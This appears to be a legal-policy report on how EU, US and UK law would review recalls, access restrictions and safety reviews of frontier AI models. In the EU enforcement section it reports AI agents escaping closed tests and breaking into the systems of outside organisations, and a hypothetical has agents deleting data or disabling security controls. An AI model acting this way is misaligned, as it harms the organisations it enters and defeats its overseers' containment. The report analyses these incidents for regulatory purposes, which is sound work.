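An evaluation goes deeper, since the office may ask for access to the model and even its source code, and may appoint outside experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the office may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards before it asks for access. Mougan and colleagues' graph of burden and effectiveness is meant for choices of this kind, but it leaves out the risk of a leak, which matters more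 for a model that can write exploits. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would secure access to such a model, the Commission's spokesperson gave no specifics.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request risk mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", but a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this makes it easier to justify the harshest measure than a milder one. A court would probably correct this by applying the general principle of proportionality and requiring evidence at least as strong as for mitigation. A provider can also avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Christoph compares this to settlements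 in competition cases.

Article 94 gives providers procedural rights from the EU's product safety rules. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it may act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, which gave no reasons and set no review date, would not have met these requirements.

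Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for refusing information or access. The 1% ceiling Christoph gives for this comes from Article 99, which covers AI systems.

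### Going to court

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul any other measure that has binding legal effects. A recall request probably qualifies, because refusing it can lead to a fine, but an invitation to a dialogue doesn't. Going to court does not suspend the measure. The provider must apply for suspension separately and show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm, and judges seldom treat lost revenue as irreparable.

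Users bear much of the burden of a recall but are much less able than the provider to challenge it in court. Since *Plaumann* (1963), a person who challenges a decision addressed to someone else must usually show that it affects them because of characteristics peculiar to them. A hospital that is one of 10,000 customers would fail this test. It could ask to intervene in the provider's case, but if the provider didn't sue, there would probably be no case to join.

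### What the July amendments changed

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments leave Articles 91 to 94 and 101 unchanged, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as the ChatGPT and Claude apps.

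For these systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, a large company's penalties would equal the 3% fine after 219 days. The safeguards are also more detailed. When an inspection needs a national judge's authorisation, the judge checks that it is not arbitrary or excessive. Companies get access to the office's file, and the office must share its preliminary findings and publish its decisions.

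Oddly, a company facing the recall of its chatbot has a written right to see the file, while a company facing the recall of the model behind it has to rely on the right to good administration in the EU's Charter. The outcome would probably be similar, but the model company might have to litigate to achieve it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office in 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Signing gives a provider no presumption of conformity, as the text of the July amendments confirms. But the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other providers to expect more requests for information.

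Under the Code, tiered access is one safety measure among several. Examples include limiting a service to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights at first. Signatories may use other means if they work. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise has to take steps such as restricting or recalling the model. So the company should be the first to decide whether to withdraw a model, long before the Commission considers using Article 93.

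The Code is more demanding about outside evaluators. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the signatory finds nobody suitable after a serious search. After release, evaluators should get free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against good-faith testing or train on the evaluators' data without permission. These rules partly answer RUSI's complaint that nobody has defined sufficient access, though the Code still leaves companies to judge how many evaluators are "adequate".

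Smaller companies can use simpler ways to comply, skip some reporting and ask the AI Office for help. The Code justifies this by proportionality, and also says that a provider's assessments should be as detailed as the risk warrants. Another recital cites the precautionary principle, which allows action before scientists know how large a risk is. The two principles could conflict, but the Code largely applies them to different steps. Precaution affects which risks a provider must consider, including ones that current trends only suggest, while proportionality limits how much work each risk requires. A start-up therefore can't ignore a cyber risk just because the evidence is limited, but it need not examine that risk as thoroughly as OpenAI would.

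### Europe without Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April showed how little the Act helps Europeans who want to use a model. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model within six days. The Commission still had no access in May, after four or five meetings with the company. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had formally requested access, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question.

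OpenAI executive George Osborne, a former British finance minister, offered the Commission access to the company's cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a letter. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had just declined to appear before a committee of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

Politicians treated access as a question of sovereignty. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, quotes the French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin's demand for access "on equal terms". Schaefer also reports that Washington opposed wider access for security reasons, and that the Cambridge researcher Harry Law thought Anthropic might prefer testers with a proven record. Both explanations are plausible. European banks and software companies had a legitimate grievance, because they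 could not test their defences against the model while leading American banks could.

The AI Act could not have resolved that grievance. It does not require providers to offer their models in Europe, and Article 92 gives access to the regulator for an evaluation, not to banks for their own security work. The regulator's power also depends on the model being on the EU market. Supplying it free to one European customer in the course of business could be enough, but the regulator has no power over a model that only American companies use. Limiting a model to vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is one of the Code's examples of a safety measure.

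Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos after months of requests. But that month's US export order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EU can penalise a company that refuses a regulator access, but it can't lift a US ban.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says that there were more than 30 recipients and that some requests concerned security and others copyright.

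The most important inquiry concerns the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and a similar case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation or a restriction, or imposed a fine.

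Starting with documents is the least burdensome choice, and the companies would struggle to argue that it is excessive after such incidents. It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes a closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an escape well.

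The Commission's best argument is that both companies also have systemic-risk models on the European market. Article 55 covers risks from the development of such models as well as their use, so the AI Office can ask how the companies contain and monitor these models. If the escaped model was a prototype that nobody in Europe could buy, a full evaluation of it would have a much weaker legal basis. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google has since disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a security test. The dispute will therefore probably outlast the current inquiry.

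### What member states may still restrict

The Act harmonises the rules for the whole EU market, so a member state can't add its own licensing scheme for frontier models on general safety grounds. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The treaties allow stricter national rules in a few cases, but a state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or working conditions to introduce one, and cyberattacks fall under neither.

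National authorities have also lost most of their power over chatbots that companies build on their own models. An authority that suspects a breach must ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure such as the power supply.

Four other routes remain:

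- **National security.** Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers in this field untouched. As *Elisa Eesti* suggests, a state that uses them to restrict a service must still comply with the rest of EU law.
- **The state's own use.** A government can decide which models its offices use. The Czech Republic barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's products in 2025.
- **Data protection.** Italy moved against DeepSeek's app under privacy law, which applies alongside the AI Act.
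- **Workers.** Member states may adopt rules on AI that protect employees better than the Act does.

A state that wanted to limit a frontier model to vetted users would therefore have to rely on national security, and the general proportionality test would apply because the AI Act has no rule for this.

### Would a recall survive the test?

On 11 September Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier was answering a question about the OpenAI incidents. A recall is a poor remedy for those incidents because it would stop European customers from using a commercial model but would not improve the security of a test environment in the United States.

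The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as a measure that returns them to the provider or disables their use. Recalling a hosted model would mean switching off the service in the EU, but recalling an open-weight model would achieve little because existing copies would keep working.

A recall of a hosted model has a sound basis in public law and, if the Commission names the systemic risk, a legitimate aim. Its suitability depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a bypass lets criminals use a model to attack European companies. In an invented example with 100 attackers, 30 work from inside the EU, and 10 of those get around the recall with a foreign connection. The recall stops 20 attackers and shuts out every European defender. A better classifier, which the provider would probably install worldwide, might stop 90 and shut out hardly anyone. The recall would then fail the necessity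 step, because the milder measure works better. The same result holds whenever most attackers are abroad.

A recall makes more sense if the model itself causes harm where people use it, for example if agents in European companies start deleting data or disabling security controls. Switching the model off in the EU would then stop most of the harm there. The Commission would still have to explain why it could not require the provider to disable only the agent features. Article 93 also provides for milder measures and binding commitments, so it would have to show that these would be too slow or had already failed.

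EU judges leave the Commission some discretion in technical assessments, but they examine its evidence. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. A recall based on a general fear of powerful models would fail this check. A recall would have a good chance of being upheld if it followed an evaluation under Article 92, applied until a specific flaw was fixed, and gave hospitals and utilities time to switch. A permanent recall would be defensible only if the provider could not or would not fix the problem.

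### Too heavy or too weak?

Critics have attacked the Act from both sides. GIS Reports' *The AI Act* calls it an example of "serial digital overregulation". Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. That summer, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The EU has accepted part of this criticism. In the July amendments, it concedes that compliance has been "heavier than expected" and postpones the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028.

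Most of that burden comes from the high-risk rules, which affect many ordinary companies. The duties for systemic-risk models apply to developers that spend millions on a single training run, so the cost of testing and documentation is unlikely to decide whether they release a model. Meta's point about uncertainty is more convincing, because the Code relies heavily on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and a provider may learn what they mean only when the AI Office objects.

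Farrell, who works for the think tank Pour Demain, thinks the Act is too weak. Medicines and aircraft need official approval before they reach the European market, and Farrell wants the same for systemic-risk models. Such a rule would suit open-weight models better than hosted ones. Developers can't take back weights once they release them, whereas waiting for approval of hosted models would delay defenders' access.

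Approval would also need far more staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If half of them worked full-time on approvals in teams of six, and each team needed two months per model, the unit could handle 18 models a year. The large developers each release several models a year, so a queue would form quickly. Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leave the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

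## How does the United States handle the same trade-offs?

The US government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with AI companies, and when it has forced a company to cut off users, it has used export law. American courts have no general proportionality test that would make the government justify either approach. They ask some of the same questions as European courts, but how closely they examine a measure depends on which right it affects. Most people who lose access to an AI model could invoke only the rights that courts protect least.

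### Three levels of review

American judges first decide what kind of right is at stake, and that choice sets the level of review.

| Level of review | When judges typically use it | What the measure needs | Closest European step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that restrict speech because of its content; many state laws that disadvantage resident foreigners | A compelling aim and the least restrictive means of reaching it | Necessity |
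| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws that burden speech without regard to its content | An important aim, and no burden on speech substantially greater than the aim requires | Demanding suitability and a loose form of necessity |
| Rational-basis review | Most economic regulation | A legitimate aim and a rational link to it | Suitability in its weakest form |

U.S. courts would normally apply rational-basis review to a company's loss of an AI tool, because the loss is mainly economic. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court accepted that the law might be wasteful and unnecessary in many cases, but left the legislature to weigh its advantages and disadvantages. In 1993 the Court added that challengers must refute every conceivable justification, even one the legislature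 never considered. In the EU, by contrast, a member state must prove its own justification with precise facts.

In the hypothetical choice between access controls, measure A stops no more misuse than B but shuts out 800 more legitimate users. A fails the European necessity test but easily passes rational-basis review because it does stop misuse. If the measures were content-neutral restrictions on speech, A would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, since it burdens five times as many people as B without stopping more misuse. Strict scrutiny would also rule out A but, like the European necessity test, couldn't settle the choice between B and C.

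American courts rarely take the final step and weigh burden against benefit. Justice Stephen Breyer, who sat on the Supreme Court until 2022, argued for something close to European proportionality, but the Court never adopted it as a general method. There are exceptions. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that burdens trade between states fails if the burden is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, which is nearly the European formula. Several justices have since doubted that judges can make this comparison. Courts also weigh interests when deciding what hearing the government owes someone. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they consider that person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a better procedure on the government.

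### The TikTok judgment

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the Supreme Court's most useful recent decision on restricting a digital service for security reasons. In 2024 Congress barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Congress feared that China could force ByteDance to hand over data on the app's roughly 170 million American users. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech.

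The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, two days before it took effect. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because protecting data has nothing to do with the content of videos. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement with the government, but the Court replied that intermediate scrutiny gives the government leeway to choose among solutions. When TikTok objected that other apps collect similar data, the Court answered that lawmakers need not solve a whole problem at once, and that TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified singling it out.

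A European court would have pressed harder on both points. It would have asked whether the security agreement could protect the data equally well, and the state would have had to prove that it couldn't. American officials thought they could not reliably monitor compliance with the agreement, so the law might have survived in Europe as well, but only after the court had examined that claim more closely.

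Donald Trump then declined to enforce the law for about a year while his administration arranged a sale. The delay suggests that a less abrupt deadline would have been tolerable, though it doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary. Neither *TikTok* nor intermediate scrutiny gives a court a way to revisit a restriction when the government's conduct weakens the case for it.

The TikTok ruling helps a government that wants to keep out an AI model controlled by a foreign adversary. It offers less support for orders like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, because the Court relied heavily on the judgment of Congress, which had studied TikTok for years and passed a public law. The June letter was signed by one cabinet secretary, who gave no reasons.

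### Foreign affairs and nationality

Courts defer even more when a case involves foreign policy. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned Americans who wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, to use international law peacefully. Federal law made it a crime to give listed terrorist groups training or expert advice. The Court said it was applying more than intermediate scrutiny, yet it accepted the government's view that even peaceful training could free up the group's resources and lend it legitimacy. It did not require hard proof, because officials have to act on informed predictions. An AI model that gives expert advice to a listed group would raise a similar issue, so the government could probably bar companies from serving such groups.

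Federal nationality bans also face lighter review than they would in Europe. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when states disadvantage lawful foreign residents, but in *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976) the Supreme Court let Congress deny some elderly immigrants Medicare coverage, reasoning that immigration and foreign relations are federal responsibilities. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) it applied rational-basis review to a ban on entry by nationals of several, mostly Muslim countries and upheld the ban by five votes to four. The government had chosen those countries after a worldwide review of how well each one shared information about travellers. A ban on all foreigners would not distinguish between countries in this way, but rational-basis review allows very crude rules.

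Foreigners abroad are in the weakest legal position. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating outside the United States have no rights under the US Constitution. A software company in Toronto that lost access to Claude therefore could not raise the free-speech argument that TikTok's American arm made.

### Few grounds for challenging an export control

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people can ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision because it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from that kind of review. A challenger can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or that the agency plainly exceeded its legal powers.

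The second argument is very hard to win. Commerce put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on its trade blacklist in 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute didn't allow listings for human-rights reasons. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that Commerce had crossed a clear and mandatory limit. The software company Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June ban, would have faced the same obstacles.

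The usual form of review, under the Administrative Procedure Act, can change the outcome. In 2021 the Pentagon labelled the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company under a different statute, to which that act applied. A judge found the evidence thin because it consisted largely of a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. He suspended the designation, and the Pentagon later dropped it.

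The Constitution also requires minimally fair procedures for companies with property in the United States. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2014 that judges could not second-guess the president's security decision, but that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. This resembles the European rule that a person must learn the essence of the case against them, but European judges also examine whether the evidence supports the measure, which the court in *Ralls* did not do.

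### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the ban on Anthropic's models, created a voluntary review of the most capable new models. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency then consults those agencies and decides which systems are "covered frontier models". The tests measure advanced cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall outside the review.

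Under the White House executive order, a participating developer may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to the text quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The public gets the model after those partners, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI* points out. If the partners had the model to themselves for another 30 days, ordinary defenders would wait 60 days. That is a long wait when the best open-weight model trails the closed frontier by only about 93 days, as Raschka estimated in December.

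The scheme most resembles tiered access in its use of trusted partners. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers and the government choose these partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. That could correct one weakness of the companies' own programmes, which favour large organisations.

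The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under the order itself. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, lists existing laws that could support compulsory controls on frontier models, including the Defense Production Act, export rules and emergency economic powers. Commerce's licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on export law, so the clause did not prevent it.

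### Staggering GPT-5.6

The government has also tried to influence individual releases. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to some users before others. This restriction is mild because everyone eventually gets the model and the developer can speed up or slow down the rollout as evidence arrives. A European court might well accept such a delay if the state had ordered it and explained why.

If the government only requests a delay, the people who get access last have almost nothing to challenge. The Constitution binds the government, so they would have to show that official pressure, not OpenAI's own commercial or safety reasons, caused the delay. In a similar case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had not traced the removals to the officials.

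Companies are better placed to challenge government pressure, because they know what officials told them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state commission had acted as a censor when it sent book distributors notices about objectionable titles, though it had no power to ban anything. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping the group. But a developer that sells to the government, or fears another export order, has good reasons to comply quietly. Fenwick notes that "voluntary" may carry more weight when the government is such an important customer.

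### A framework the public cannot read

The government kept the details of the voluntary framework confidential. On 9 September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that early access gives the government "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public".

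They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. A small developer can't prepare for a test without knowing roughly what it involves. Secrecy harms open-weight developers differently. The review excludes American open-weight models, and outsiders can't see what reason, if any, the framework gives for this.

Officials have good reason to classify the test questions, because developers could train their models to look weak on them and attackers could learn which flaws worry the government. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for trusted partners, the time limits or the number of models reviewed. Anthropic publishes detailed entry conditions for its cyber programme, and this does not appear to have helped attackers get in.

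### The White House Accord

In September the administration turned from access to the companies' internal controls. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

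- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

None of the four layers concerns who may use a model. The Accord sets no user tiers, rules on nationality or conditions for publishing weights. Its language on hacking covers models that break into systems on their own, as several signatories' models had done. Better monitoring could still affect access indirectly, because a company that can detect misuse reliably has less reason to shut people out in advance.

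The document is only a page long without the signatures, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' work itself has no deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six signatories,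 although Amazon publishes its own open-weight models.

An audit could supply evidence that a proportionality review needs. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring catches nearly all serious abuse, the company or the government would struggle to defend a strict vetting rule for the same model. But someone would have to publish the result, which the announced commitments do not require.

### What the states require

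The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly make companies disclose information. For a new frontier model, California's SB 53 requires a transparency report that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. California's law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

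California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law doesn't specify who should get access to a model, but it can make a developer's own commitments enforceable. If a framework commits a developer to offer a dangerous model only to vetted users, and the developer then opens the model to everyone, the state can seek a penalty. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons.

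Lawmakers in California and New York considered limits on access to frontier AI before settling for transparency requirements. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in 2025, but amendments in March 2026 removed it.

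Disclosure rules may face closer scrutiny in court than a nationality ban. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they treat categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to speak on controversial subjects. Reports about a model's hacking ability are more factual and would probably face less scrutiny. Even so, the American system gives a company more protection against having to publish a report than it gives a foreign user against losing the product altogether. A test that started from the size of the burden would give the user more protection.

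Federal law may replace the state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and bar states from adding their own. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 against what the White House called costly and inconsistent state rules.

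### Why the administration rejects licensing

The administration's main reason is competition with China. Trump abandoned an earlier draft of the June order on 21 May because it "could dull America's edge" in AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. That draft would have given the government 90 days with new models, rather than the 30 in the June order. *Trump signs scaled-back AI executive order setting 30-day voluntary safety review* quotes Trump as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead". The White House fact sheet says that private companies lead the field, that government should be their partner, and that officials should not pick winners and losers.

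The concern about delay is reasonable. If a laboratory releases four major models a year and each waits 90 days for approval, one of them is almost always waiting. At 30 days each, the waits total 120 days a year. A licensing agency would also need staff who understand these models, and the government has struggled to hire them. The Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technical specialists, had taken on only 10 people by early June, six months after its launch.

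The voluntary system has been fast, with a review framework in place within about three months of the order. By comparison, the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. American officials can also change the tests whenever models improve, without asking Congress, which is a serious advantage because the technology can outgrow a legal threshold in little more than a year.

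The argument that licensing would let officials pick winners is weaker. Officials who help choose trusted partners in private already favour some companies over others, and a licence with published conditions would give them less room to do so. The June ban was a licence requirement, which undermines the claim that avoiding licensing spares innovators from heavy regulation.

### Can anyone check suitability and necessity?

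Judging the 30-day window requires knowing how fast the trusted partners fix the flaws a new model finds. Suppose a model finds 2,000 serious flaws. If the partners can patch 60 a day, they finish in about 33 days and the window is about right. If they patch 20 a day, they fix 600 in 30 days, and even the 90 days in the earlier draft would leave 200 unpatched. The government could measure the real rate, since the order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. Until it publishes that rate, outsiders cannot tell whether 30 days is too short, too long or irrelevant.

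Necessity is even harder to judge. A company may decline to take part in the review, so for the developer it may be the mildest option available. But for a hospital or researcher left off the partner list, it makes little difference whether the developer agreed to the delay or the state ordered it. They would need the test results, the partner criteria and the government's reasons to judge whether a shorter delay or a larger group of partners would have worked as well, and they have none of these.

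American courts are unlikely to fill this gap. They usually review only final decisions with legal consequences, not requests or joint choices of partners, and freedom-of-information law exempts classified material and confidential business information. Congress could demand the documents, and the coalition sent its letter to congressional leaders as well as the president.

The administration could fix much of this without creating a licence or changing the length of the 30-day review. It could publish everything except the test questions, announce when each model's review starts and ends, and give a short written reason to companies it turns down for partner status.

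## How do the United Kingdom, China and South Korea compare?

Of the three countries, South Korea comes closest to the EU, because it has a law for the largest AI models and a constitution that requires restrictions to be proportionate. The United Kingdom has an equally developed proportionality test but hardly any frontier AI law to apply it to. China has the most detailed rules for public AI services, but its courts have little power to question them.

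### Britain tests models by invitation

The British government's main instrument is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models with their developers' cooperation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) said AISI had tested more than 30 models by April. Narayan added that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

AISI can't force a company to hand over a model. It relies on the companies' goodwill, and only legislation could change this, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Cooperation lapsed for a while in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models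 with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The White House withdrew its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats the withdrawal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. A European court would probably have asked why British testers could not use the models on American servers in the meantime. No court could consider that question, because the White House had only made a request and AISI had no right to the models.

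### Still no frontier AI statute

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including weak safeguards for irreversible releases and the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt their deployment. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called the existing law "patchy and confused".

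Ministers have not ruled out AI legislation. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on during Britain's G20 presidency next year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security duties for essential services, data centres and IT providers but does not set up a licence for AI models.

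One of the principles Burnham gave MPs is that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That is tiered access as government policy, but he did not explain who counts as a good actor or who would decide. British judges already have a method for reviewing the idea if ministers put it into law.

### The bank that the Treasury singled out

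In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in Britain's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck the order down in 2013. Lord Reed, one of the judges, set out four questions that the whole court accepted, although he disagreed with the majority about the result. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) gives them in full. In short:

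1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the effects on the people concerned outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

The third question in the British test can rule out some access controls that the EU's necessity step can't. In the hypothetical choice between measures B and C, the EU's step can't rule out the stricter C, because C stops 95 misuse attempts in 100 and B stops only 90. A British judge may ask whether stopping only 90 would *unacceptably* compromise the aim. If not, C fails at the third question and the outcome no longer depends on balancing. A government can still define its aim as stopping 95, but it has less to gain from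 doing so.

Lord Reed warned judges not to push this question too far. He quoted the American judge Harry Blackmun, who said that any judge with some imagination can think of something "a little less drastic" in almost any situation. Courts therefore let the government decide exactly where to draw the line, so C might survive.

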